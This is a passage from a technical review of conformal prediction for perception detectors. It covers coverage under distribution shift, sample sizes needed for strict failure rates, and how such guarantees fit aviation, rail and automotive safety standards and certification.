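More moves failed at the looser limit because the thresholds that met the 1% limit after a move did so by rejecting most boxes. They kept at most 29% of the correct boxes, and some kept almost none, which left few false claims. On nuScenes, the ensemble found only 39.8% of the labelled cars before any boxes were rejected, so keeping 29% of the correct boxes would leave about 12% of the cars detected.

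To see what had changed between conditions, Patel and Jung also measured how well uncertainty separates wrong boxes from correct ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Threshold moved | Share of boxes that are wrong before rejection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
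| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.729 to 0.655 |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% to 55% | 0.749 to 0.905 |

At long range, the detectors produced more wrong boxes and their uncertainty was less informative. In rain, their uncertainty was as informative as before, but they produced more wrong boxes, spread differently over the frames. With a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong boxes per frame rose from 9% to 17%.

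The threshold set on nuScenes failed on KITTI, even though uncertainty separated correct boxes from wrong ones much better there. Correct boxes on KITTI had about half the uncertainty of those on nuScenes, so the old threshold was too lenient and accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Keeping the same threshold after switching to a better detector could cause the same problem.

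These failures were calculated from frames that are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each recording as a single case. The results were conclusive for only 5 of the 240 outcomes, and those five all met the 10% limit on nuScenes. At the 1% limit, their method needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI has only 45 drives.

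The correct way of counting therefore does not show whether the thresholds can be moved safely. The results by frame still deserve attention, because the moves that had consistently failed did so again when the team assigned each whole recording to either selection or testing. Overlap between the two sets thus does not explain the failures, but a few unusual recordings might, especially in rain.

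Patel and Jung suggest using either a separate threshold for each condition or a common threshold that passes the selection test in every condition. Separate thresholds are easy to use for distance, which comes from the box, but rain requires another signal, and the safety analysis has to include that signal's errors. A common threshold doesn't need a signal to identify the condition. In their tests on near and far cars, it never exceeded the limit, but it rejected more correct boxes at short range than a threshold chosen for that range.

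### Reweighting the calibration data

If an engineer knows how the mix of conditions has changed, they can correct for it without new labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the method for *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between input and truth as it was. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = density of x in operation / density of x in calibration.

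To set the margin, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose error the engineer treats as infinitely large.

The vehicle whose calibration set has 900 daytime boxes and 100 night boxes now drives half of its time at night. Each daytime box therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each night box gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. With these weights, overall coverage is at least 90% for the new mix, although it can still be lower at night than by day.

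Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable. The effective sample size is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², which here gives 360 instead of 1,000. In a version for risk control, described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

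Nobody knows the densities of full images. An engineer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from operating images, but the guarantee assumes the weights are correct. According to the risk-control paper, a guarantee for estimated weights would need a further proof.

Weighting also fails if the calibration set has no cases like the new ones. For example, reweighting errors from daytime images cannot show how a detector will perform in snow. In the study of video search, weighting fully restored coverage for a shift from one dataset to another, but had no effect in the opposite direction because the calibration data did not cover the new cases.

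As of November 2026, Taylor and colleagues knew of no work that had applied weighting to a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather. For named conditions such as day and night, calibrating each group separately gives a stronger guarantee than weighting if each group has enough labels.

### Guarantees that weaken as the shift grows

Another approach accepts some drop in coverage and tries to limit it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance between calibration and operating data is d, and the calibration set is independent of the new case, coverage is at least 1 − α − d. For conformal risk control, the allowed loss rises by at most d times the largest possible loss.

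When the share of night driving rises from 10% to 50%, d is 0.4, because day and night images do not overlap. The bound then guarantees only 50% coverage, while actual coverage in the example is 70%. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst possible errors on the additional night images.

d is also unknown, because measuring it would require a full description of both distributions. Taylor and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to calibration cases thought to differ from the current one. On synthetic time series with sudden changes and an allowed miss rate of 20%, it lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%. Its bound still contains the unknown distance, so choosing the weights is a matter of judgement.

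*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses a different distance, which measures how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its method calibrates a classifier on unlabelled new data by using the classifier's own predictions as labels, then loosens the cut-off by a margin. The guaranteed coverage depends on the size of the shift and on the classifier's loss on the original data. Unlike the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one is therefore weaker when the classifier is poor, because the calibration treats its wrong predictions as correct labels.

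These studies report no test of either method on an object detector. Before using either bound in a safety argument, a developer would also have to justify a limit on the shift, which is hard for weather or places missing from the calibration data.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

*Adaptive conformal inference* instead learns from its failures. After each case, the system checks whether the output contained the truth and adjusts the error level for the next case. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule as

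α_next = α_now + γ(α − err),

where err is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers the working error level by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. Lower values widen the margins, so nine successes offset one failure.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. If the working level falls below 0, the system outputs everything possible and cannot fail, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the output is empty and must fail, so the level falls. If the level in this example starts at 0.1, it can never fall below −0.009, so the number of failures can never exceed a tenth of the cases by more than 11. That excess hardly matters over 100,000 cases, but a dozen failures could occur in a row when a vehicle enters a dark tunnel, or more if a long run of successes has narrowed the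 margins beforehand. The guarantee can also still hold on average when wide margins by day offset failures at night.

The rule needs the truth after each case, and it may arrive late. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for delayed truth, in a version that moves the margin directly. If the margin changes in steps of size η, the truth lies in a range of width b and arrives τ cases late, then after T cases the failure rate differs from α by at most

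(b + τη)/(ηT).

For a box edge in an image 1,000 pixels wide, with one-pixel steps and 100,000 cases, this is about one percentage point if the truth arrives at once and 11 points if it arrives 10,000 cases late.

Online adjustment needs the true outcomes, which are eventually known for a weather forecast but not for the position of every pedestrian near a car. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) tested online adjustment on a related vision task, estimating the distance of each pixel, and assumed that the true distance was available for a small set of pixels. That is plausible for a vehicle with a second sensor. For a detector, a second sensor could check the position of boxes around objects that it also detects, but a pedestrian that both systems miss would not be counted as a failure. A runway detector is a better candidate, because after landing the airline could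 use the recorded flight path to work out the runway's true position in each image.

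## How far is a coverage level from a safety requirement?

A guarantee can hold in the conditions of use and still allow far too many failures. The railway studies used an error level of 0.1, which permits one failure in ten, and the runway study used 0.3. Safety rules for aircraft and trains limit the most dangerous failures to about one per billion hours. Comparing an error level with a safety limit takes several steps, because the first is a share of boxes or images and the second is a rate per hour.

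### Failure rates in aviation, rail and road rules

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US aviation regulator on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It sorts failures by their effect and gives an acceptable rate for each class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) contains similar limits for electronic systems on railways. For roads, a footnote in the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a figure based on accident data but lets manufacturers use other measures.

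| Field | Effect of the failure | Acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Aviation | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| Rail | Accident affecting many people, with several deaths | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour |
| Rail | Accident affecting very few people, with at least one death | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour |
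| Road | Deaths from all causes together | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. No aircraft flies that long, so the FAA defines the rate as the failures expected over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability of the failure on a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours.

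The aviation and rail limits apply to each dangerous failure separately. The UK government's *Regulatory Article 1230*, a rule for military aircraft, explains the strictest limit. Technical faults used to cause about one crash per 10 million flying hours, and a large airliner has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a crash, so each kind is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The road figure covers every cause of death, so the allowance for missed objects alone is smaller.

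The FAA's method gives a first impression of the gap. Suppose that a landing system relied on one runway box per flight, that flights last two hours, and that a box that cuts off part of the runway could cause serious injuries. An error level of 0.3 would allow 0.15 such failures per flight hour. The limit of 10⁻⁷ allows a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, which is 1.5 million times smaller than 0.3. (A real landing system would have other ways to notice a bad box.)

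These limits were also designed mainly for equipment that breaks. The automotive standard ISO 26262 has a measure of this kind, which *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes as an average probability of failure per hour over the product's life. But the hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so the measure does not cover cases where an intact network misses a pedestrian. European rail law has a closer category, the *systematic failure*, which recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. A detector that misses the same signal in the same low sun fits this definition. For systematic failures, the European Commission requires suitable safety and quality processes in addition to the numerical limit.

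The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving sets no single performance figure (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must instead show that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, June 2026).

### How many cases a small error level needs

A conformal margin is finite only if its rank does not exceed the number of calibration errors, which for one edge means

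(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With a separate margin for each of the four edges, each edge gets α/4, and n must be at least 4/α − 1. Recording only the largest of the four errors for each box returns this minimum to 1/α − 1.

Testing the finished system takes a similar amount of data. The calculation is the same as for a wrapper's leaf without failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough failure-free cases N to bring (1 − p)ᴺ down to 5%:

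N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Error level | Calibration, one margin | Calibration, four margins | Failure-free test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 399 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 3,999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million | about 4 million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of test cases needed at the 1% level from 299 to 473.

In the second railway study, Andéol and colleagues marked 3,508 signals in 41 videos of about an hour and a half each, or about 57 signals per hour. At that rate, collecting four million signals would take about 70,000 hours of video, or eight years of continuous recording. Taking frames more often would not help much, because the extra frames would mostly show the same signals. The team kept detections at least five seconds apart for this reason.

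Labels would also have to be almost perfect, because wrong labels are most harmful at strict error levels. With the minimum number of cases, one badly drawn label among a million can set the margin for every box.

A better detector makes the margins smaller but does not reduce the number of test cases needed. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a million would take three million test cases, even if the detector never failed.

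### The spread between calibration sets

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the margin computed from any one set can have coverage above or below the target. The distribution of that coverage is known exactly when the calibration cases are independent and no two errors are equal.

Each of the n calibration errors is at least as large as some share of all future errors. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The margin is the k-th smallest calibration error, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of the n shares, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

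With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the formula gives k = 901, and coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. With 39 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 4.7 points, and one calibration set in 30 gives coverage below 80%.

At very small error levels, the spread is large relative to the failure rate. Suppose the engineer has n calibration cases, the minimum for one edge, and uses the largest calibration error as the margin. The true failure rate then exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, or about 37%, and exceeds 2α with probability about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, the engineer needs enough cases that (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 5%. This is the same condition as in the failure-free test, and it takes about three times as many calibration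 cases as a finite margin does.

With more data, the engineer can get this confidence by choosing a higher rank. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, using the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st gives 95% confidence that this particular margin has at least 90% coverage.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose replacing the usual guarantee with a probability statement about a single predictor's coverage. They study models that stand in for slow engineering simulations, such as those used to predict structural failure in an aircraft. An engineer may want a separate error estimate for each region of the airframe but have only a few simulated cases for some regions. Their guarantee remains informative with few cases and approaches the usual one as the data grow. The same problem arises in perception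 when setting a separate margin for fog or for a rare class of road user. Their guarantee would show how uncertain that margin's coverage is, but it could not reach a stricter error level than the data support.

### From images to hours

The danger comes from a detector failing for long enough at the wrong moment, so it is misleading to divide an hourly safety limit by the number of images per hour. A camera that takes 25 images per second produces 90,000 in an hour, and dividing a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour by that number gives an allowed failure rate of about 10⁻¹² per image. This calculation assumes that every failed image is an independent chance of an accident.

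A driverless train might meet two stop signals per hour, each in view for ten seconds, or 250 images. Its detector might miss the signal in 1% of those images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a signal in all 250 images would be practically zero. If the detector instead missed one signal in 100 in every image and always found the others, the train would overlook a stop signal about once in 50 hours. The failure rate per image is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot work out the hourly rate from that figure alone and has to count how often the detector misses a signal for a whole approach.

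The calculation then has three factors:

accident rate = encounters per hour × P(the detector fails throughout the encounter) × P(nothing else prevents the accident).

If nothing else can prevent an accident, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the detector to fail on only one approach in 20 million. Demonstrating this takes about 60 million failure-free approaches, or 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains running eight hours a day would need about ten years.

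Now suppose a separate protection system fails to stop the train in only one of every 10,000 cases where the detector misses a stop signal. The detector is then allowed to miss one stop signal in 2,000, and about 6,000 failure-free approaches would demonstrate that it meets this limit. European rail law allows such reasoning. If a failure does not lead directly to an accident, the developer may use a less demanding limit after showing that *barriers* (safeguards outside the system) keep risk at the same level.

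Errors also differ in their consequences. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper from the French rail safety authority, describes a detector that reports a clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for a person, animal, tree or rock, so mistaking a tree for a rock does not change its response. It accelerates for smoke, because stopping beside a fire could be dangerous. The safety argument therefore depends on how reliably the detector identifies a clear track and smoke, rather than on its accuracy over all outputs. Similarly, ordinary coverage counts a box that cuts a strip off a signal's post and one that cuts off a lamp as equal failures, although the first may be harmless and the second may not be.

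A developer can avoid some of these problems by calibrating on whole encounters from the start. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built an alarm to warn test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. They simulated flights with varied aircraft parameters until they had 50 that became unsafe, and used one moment from each to calibrate the alarm. The error level therefore refers to the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning, which stayed below the chosen level on test flights.

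Such a figure is much easier to use in a safety calculation. If one manoeuvre in 100 would become unsafe and the alarm misses at most 10% of those, at most one in 1,000 becomes unsafe without a warning. But each unsafe flight now provides only one calibration case, and with 50 cases a conformal rule cannot support an error level below 1/51, or about 2%. The study was a proof of concept that used a simple simulated aircraft with known measurements and no camera.

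### Two channels and shared failures

Adding a second detector can lower the performance required of each one. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, they both miss one obstacle in a million. The developer could then test each detector on about 3,000 cases without a failure, instead of testing the pair on three million.

Independence is hard to obtain when both detectors look at the same scene. Suppose fog is present in 1% of encounters, and each of two cameras misses 10% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% otherwise. Each then misses 0.11% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 joint misses per million encounters. The actual number, even if the cameras' misses are independent within each kind of weather, is

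0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0001,

or 100 per million. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog, where both cameras are at their worst. Replacing one camera with a radar that misses 0.11% in any weather would bring the figure back to 1.2 per million, if nothing else affected both sensors. The radar is no better than the camera on average, but it does not get worse in the same conditions.

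Under the FAA's rules, a set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. If two cameras both failed in the same fog, that would therefore probably count as a single failure.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in guidance on the road regulation, accepts dividing a risk limit between several weaknesses if an accident requires all of them at once. The developer has to show from the system's architecture that they occur with some statistical independence, because tests of each channel alone don't show how often the channels fail together. Without an engineering argument for independence, the developer has to test the channels together, and showing that they fail together less than once in a million cases still takes about three million cases.

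There is also a price in availability. If the vehicle stops whenever either channel detects an obstacle, false alarms from both channels cause stops.

### Perception bounds in planning and verification

A coverage guarantee describes boxes, but a safety argument has to show where the vehicle can go. *Reachability analysis* makes this connection. It calculates every state that a system could reach from a set of starting states, and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Engineers can write down how a car moves and how its controller reacts, but they have no such equations for a camera image and the network that interprets it. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replace the image and the network with a bound on their combined error:

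y = g(x) + v,

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the controller needs, such as the car's position in its lane, y is the network's estimate and v is the error. The argument then has four steps:

1. Record many complete runs and compute the error at each time step.
2. Use conformal prediction to find bounds that hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Calculate all the states the car could reach if the errors stay within these bounds.
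4. Check that none of these states is unsafe.

If the check succeeds, the car stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

The simplest way to cover a whole run is to calibrate each of its T time steps separately at error level α/T. For 100 steps and α = 0.05, the level is 0.0005 per step, and a finite bound requires at least 1,999 recorded runs. Reducing each run to one score requires only 19 runs, although a single bound for all steps can be too wide where the errors are small.

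Perception errors often depend on the vehicle's state. Images may blur at high speed, for example, and laser pulses may reflect badly at certain angles to a wall. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions, each with its own error bound and confidence level, while keeping the overall guarantee for the run. They use a search algorithm to choose regions that keep the bounds tight. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. In both tests, the reachable sets were much smaller than with earlier bounds that varied by time step.

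In this approach, detector quality directly affects whether the verification succeeds. A poor network produces wide bounds, so the calculated states spread out and some reach the edge of the road. The verification then fails, even though a coverage guarantee for the same network would still be valid.

However, the error level carries over to the result. If a run lasts ten seconds, α = 0.05 allows up to 18 unsafe runs per hour of driving. The real number may be much lower, because an error outside the bounds does not always lead to an accident, but the proof does not account for this. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per run would require at least ten million recorded runs. The method also assumes that the network estimates a known quantity. Failing to draw a box around a pedestrian is not an error in such an estimate, so this form of the argument does not cover missed objects.

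*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applies conformal prediction to obstacle detection for a robot that plans its own path. The planner's decisions affect what the robot sees. Larger bounding boxes may send the robot around the other side of a table, where the detector makes different errors, so images collected along old paths are not exchangeable with the new ones. The method therefore calibrates on whole environments and requires the boxes to be large enough from every sampled viewpoint in each one. The guarantee then applies to a new environment, whichever path a safe planner chooses. As in the other methods that treat a whole run as one case, the number of calibration environments limits how small the error level can be.

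### Is modest coverage useful in a redundant system?

In 2022, Alecu and colleagues found that machine learning fell far short of rail and automotive safety objectives. They considered conformal prediction as one of several possible remedies and questioned each. Detectors have improved since, but the sample sizes have not changed. If a detector has to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on its own, a guarantee at the 90% level is practically irrelevant, and no realistic calibration set would support a guarantee that is strict enough.

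EPSF objects to judging the detector alone, because the safety demonstration applies to the whole system, of which the learned model is one part. It also says that a model that acts without human review needs a guaranteed accuracy, while one that advises a human operator needs at least a stated expected accuracy and other ways for the operator to check its output. Coverage of 90% could meet the second requirement. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a talk for the International Union of Railways, argues against banning new technologies from safety-critical systems, because a ban would leave those systems with limited functions and outdated or unsupported equipment.

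The disagreement is about what the rest of the system can do without the detector. A detector that fails in one encounter in ten lowers the accident rate by at most a factor of ten compared with no detector. If the limit requires a factor of ten million, other components have to supply the remaining factor of a million, and the developer has to show that they don't fail in the same situations as the detector. A railway with separate train protection may come close to this. A car on a city street usually has to rely on its own sensors to find a pedestrian, and those sensors are all exposed to the same darkness, rain and parked vans.

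If an independent safeguard can meet the safety limit alone, the coverage figure is not needed for safety. In CLEARSY's design, the safety argument rests entirely on the controller that checks the model's proposals. Better perception then reduces unnecessary stops, and the operator can judge from the delays whether 90% coverage is enough.

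## Where would such evidence fit in certification?

The developer of a landing aid or a driverless train needs an authority or independent assessor outside the design team to accept the system's safety argument. This acceptance is called *certification*, and it is based on evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and that the developer built it by a controlled process. The approval applies only within the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system is specified to operate, such as daylight landings in clear weather.

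A coverage theorem supports one statement in the file the assessor receives, that corrected boxes contain their objects at a certain rate. The assessor also needs to know why that rate is good enough, whether the data represent the domain, and what the system does when a box is wrong.

The word "coverage" has other meanings in certification documents:

- *Structural coverage* is the share of a program's code that the tests have run.
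- *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of failures that a safety mechanism detects.
- *Coverage of the operational design domain* is the extent to which data and tests include all the conditions in it.

An assessor who asks for complete coverage of the domain therefore wants images of every kind of runway and light, not wider margins.

### Why older software standards do not fit

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement and test it. A neural network has no line of code for recognising a runway, only millions of weights set by training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give a network 100% structural coverage, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

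*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report's diagnosis that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Although a frozen network normally gives the same output for the same image, nobody can deduce from the requirements what it will output for an image they have not tried. Evidence about new images therefore has to be statistical, so methods like conformal prediction may have a role.

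### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on *learning assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. In guidance published as a series of concept papers, EASA asks applicants to define performance measures, check the model on independent data and document where all the data came from. One objective, LM-04, is to quantify bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants would usually meet it by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

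A conformal result is a bound of this kind. It limits the average failure rate on new cases, and unlike bounds based on a network's complexity, it does not get weaker as the network gets larger. But it applies only to new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration data, while EASA also wants evidence of robustness in adverse and unusual situations.

The European rules are not final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each area of aviation in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, with comments due by August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. In the meantime, the agency can approve individual projects through special conditions, as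 it was already doing in 2023.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority should ask applicants about the limits of the intended domain, the choice and labelling of data, behaviour in edge cases, and the detection of data drift after deployment. The paper mentions neither uncertainty estimates nor conformal prediction, but uncertainty does appear in one of the agency's worked examples, a landing system by Daedalean. According to AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024), the system gives the aircraft's position relative to the runway, together with uncertainty and validity flags.

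In the United States, the FAA starts from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. Conformal methods supply something close to two of them, the expected error in use and a "level of confidence", which is a quantitative statistical assessment of how good an output is. Others, such as the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, need separate evidence.

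Both authorities have taken part in work on a joint standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of December 31, 2026.

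The FAA has criticised the draft for focusing on the development process rather than the finished model. Conformal evidence suits the FAA's preference because an engineer computes it from the finished model's errors, without knowing how the model was trained. It contributes much less to a process-based assessment.

Aviation engineers grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing above level C, and EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B either. A runway detector whose unnoticed error could crash an aircraft is therefore excluded, even with 99.9% coverage. The same detector might qualify as an aid for a pilot who can see the runway.

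The draft also covers only models that do not adapt during operation. A fixed conformal margin is compatible with this restriction. Adaptive conformal inference, which changes the margin after each success or failure, would probably be much harder to get accepted, even though the network itself stays frozen.

### Road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization has three relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI specifically. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog falls mainly under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

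ISO 21448 requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and engineers can derive targets for the detector from these criteria. They also have to evaluate how the system responds to *triggering conditions* (specific conditions, such as heavy rain, that can set off hazardous behaviour). Patel and Jung note that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and leaves open whether its conclusion holds in another. They conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for a second condition only after a test in the second. The test report should include the share of correct boxes that the system kept and the number of independent recordings.

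Patel and Jung also describe a provision of ISO/PAS 8800 that is useful for conformal results. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs, its developers must identify this limit and report it to the team building the surrounding system. A detector that meets its coverage target by day but not at night could still be acceptable if the vehicle team bars night driving or adds another sensor.

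ISO 26262 offers a different route through run-time monitoring. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor that checks an AI component's behaviour against formal specifications and triggers a safe state when the component violates them. It treats the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, so the safety case rests on the monitor detecting the AI's failures. An uncertainty wrapper could have the same role. However, as Groß and colleagues point out, engineers working to traditional standards estimate failure probabilities at design time, using fault trees that connect component failures to accidents. An uncertainty estimate that changes from image to image has no obvious place in such a tree. The developer can supply a fixed number by measuring, before release, what share of the detector's failures the wrapper flags.

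### Railways

European rail developers mainly work with EN 50126 for the safety life cycle, EN 50129 for the safety case of electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, for software. EN 50716 grades development techniques by how critical the software is, and these grades suit hand-written programs better than trained networks. For significant changes to the railway, an independent assessment body must also review how the developer identified and controlled the risks.

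A conformal result would enter the safety case as technical evidence about one component. The developer would have to justify the method to the assessor from first principles, including its assumption that future lines resemble the calibration lines.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the level and the measures they used. The Act does not specify a figure or a statistical method. A provider could declare coverage as one of the accuracy measures, but for a detector, coverage without recall would be misleading.

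These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted a delay in June 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the obligations are unchanged but will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management, and the later date is for AI in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reform more cosmetic than real and argues that it mainly buys time.

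For aircraft, trains and cars, the Act applies mostly through each sector's own rules, which must take its high-risk requirements into account. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains that EASA proposed its specifications in response to this provision.

None of these documents requires conformal prediction. The table shows the nearest request in each.

| Document | Nearest request | Possible role of a conformal result |
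|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Quantified bounds on generalisation | One way to supply a bound |
| FAA expectations | Expected error and level of confidence | One way to supply both |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Verification against performance requirements | Compatible if the margin is fixed |
| ISO 26262 | Safety mechanisms that detect failures | Only as a trigger for such a mechanism |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable risk, including under triggering conditions | Compatible if tested in each condition |
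| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements, with limits reported | Compatible, and can show where a target fails |
| Rail standards | A safety case open to independent assessment | Compatible as evidence about one component |
| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, declared to users | Compatible as one declared measure |

### Which steps a conformal result can fill

Certification runs from the first requirement to the end of the system's service life. Conformal methods contribute to most of the steps but are not sufficient for any of them.

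| Step | What conformal methods can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | A measurable form, such as "99% of boxes contain the whole runway" | The value 99%, from the system's safety analysis |
| Data management | The minimum number of calibration cases | Proof that the data represent the domain, and correct labels |
| Training | A comparison of candidates by margin | Recall, precision and small errors |
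| Verification on independent data | A calibrated threshold and margin | Test results, including missed objects and false alarms |
| Installation on the vehicle's computer | A margin recalibrated for the installed version | Proof that the installed model performs like the trained one |
| Run-time monitoring | Large boxes or high wrapper bounds as warnings | Detection of unfamiliar inputs, and a safe response |
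| Surveillance after deployment | A target against which to compare new data | New labels, incident reports and the authority to stop operation |

**Performance requirements.** *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) proposes writing safety requirements for perception as limits on uncertainty. For each driving situation, the requirement should specify which facts the system must establish, at what range, how soon and with how much uncertainty. A coverage level can express how much uncertainty is allowed, but a box that encloses a pedestrian counts towards coverage even if the system produces it two seconds too late.

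Czarnecki and Salay also identify seven sources of perceptual uncertainty. Three (scenes that are hard to see, sensor limits, and model errors) enlarge the conformal margin to the extent that they occur in the calibration data. Labelling mistakes also affect the margin, but one cannot tell from the margin whether the detector or the label was wrong. The other three (an unclear definition of the object, gaps in the development data, and differences between development and operation) can leave the margin too small without any sign of it in the calibration results.

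For example, the developers may never have decided whether a person on an electric scooter is a pedestrian. If the labellers left these riders out of the pedestrian labels, the detector can meet its coverage target for pedestrians without ever drawing a box around a scooter rider.

**Data management.** In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret EASA's guidance as requiring evidence that the data cover the whole operational design domain. This is difficult because there can be so many combinations of conditions. If six conditions, such as distance, haze and the height of the sun, each have five ranges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Calibrating four margins at the 90% level would take at least 39 boxes per combination, or about 609,000 in total.

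A single margin for the whole domain needs only 39 boxes, which could come from a handful of combinations of conditions. The theorem would hold for future cases drawn from those same combinations, but an assessor could not use it to judge the others. A developer can group conditions that affect the detector in similar ways, but then has to justify the grouping with test results or physical reasons.

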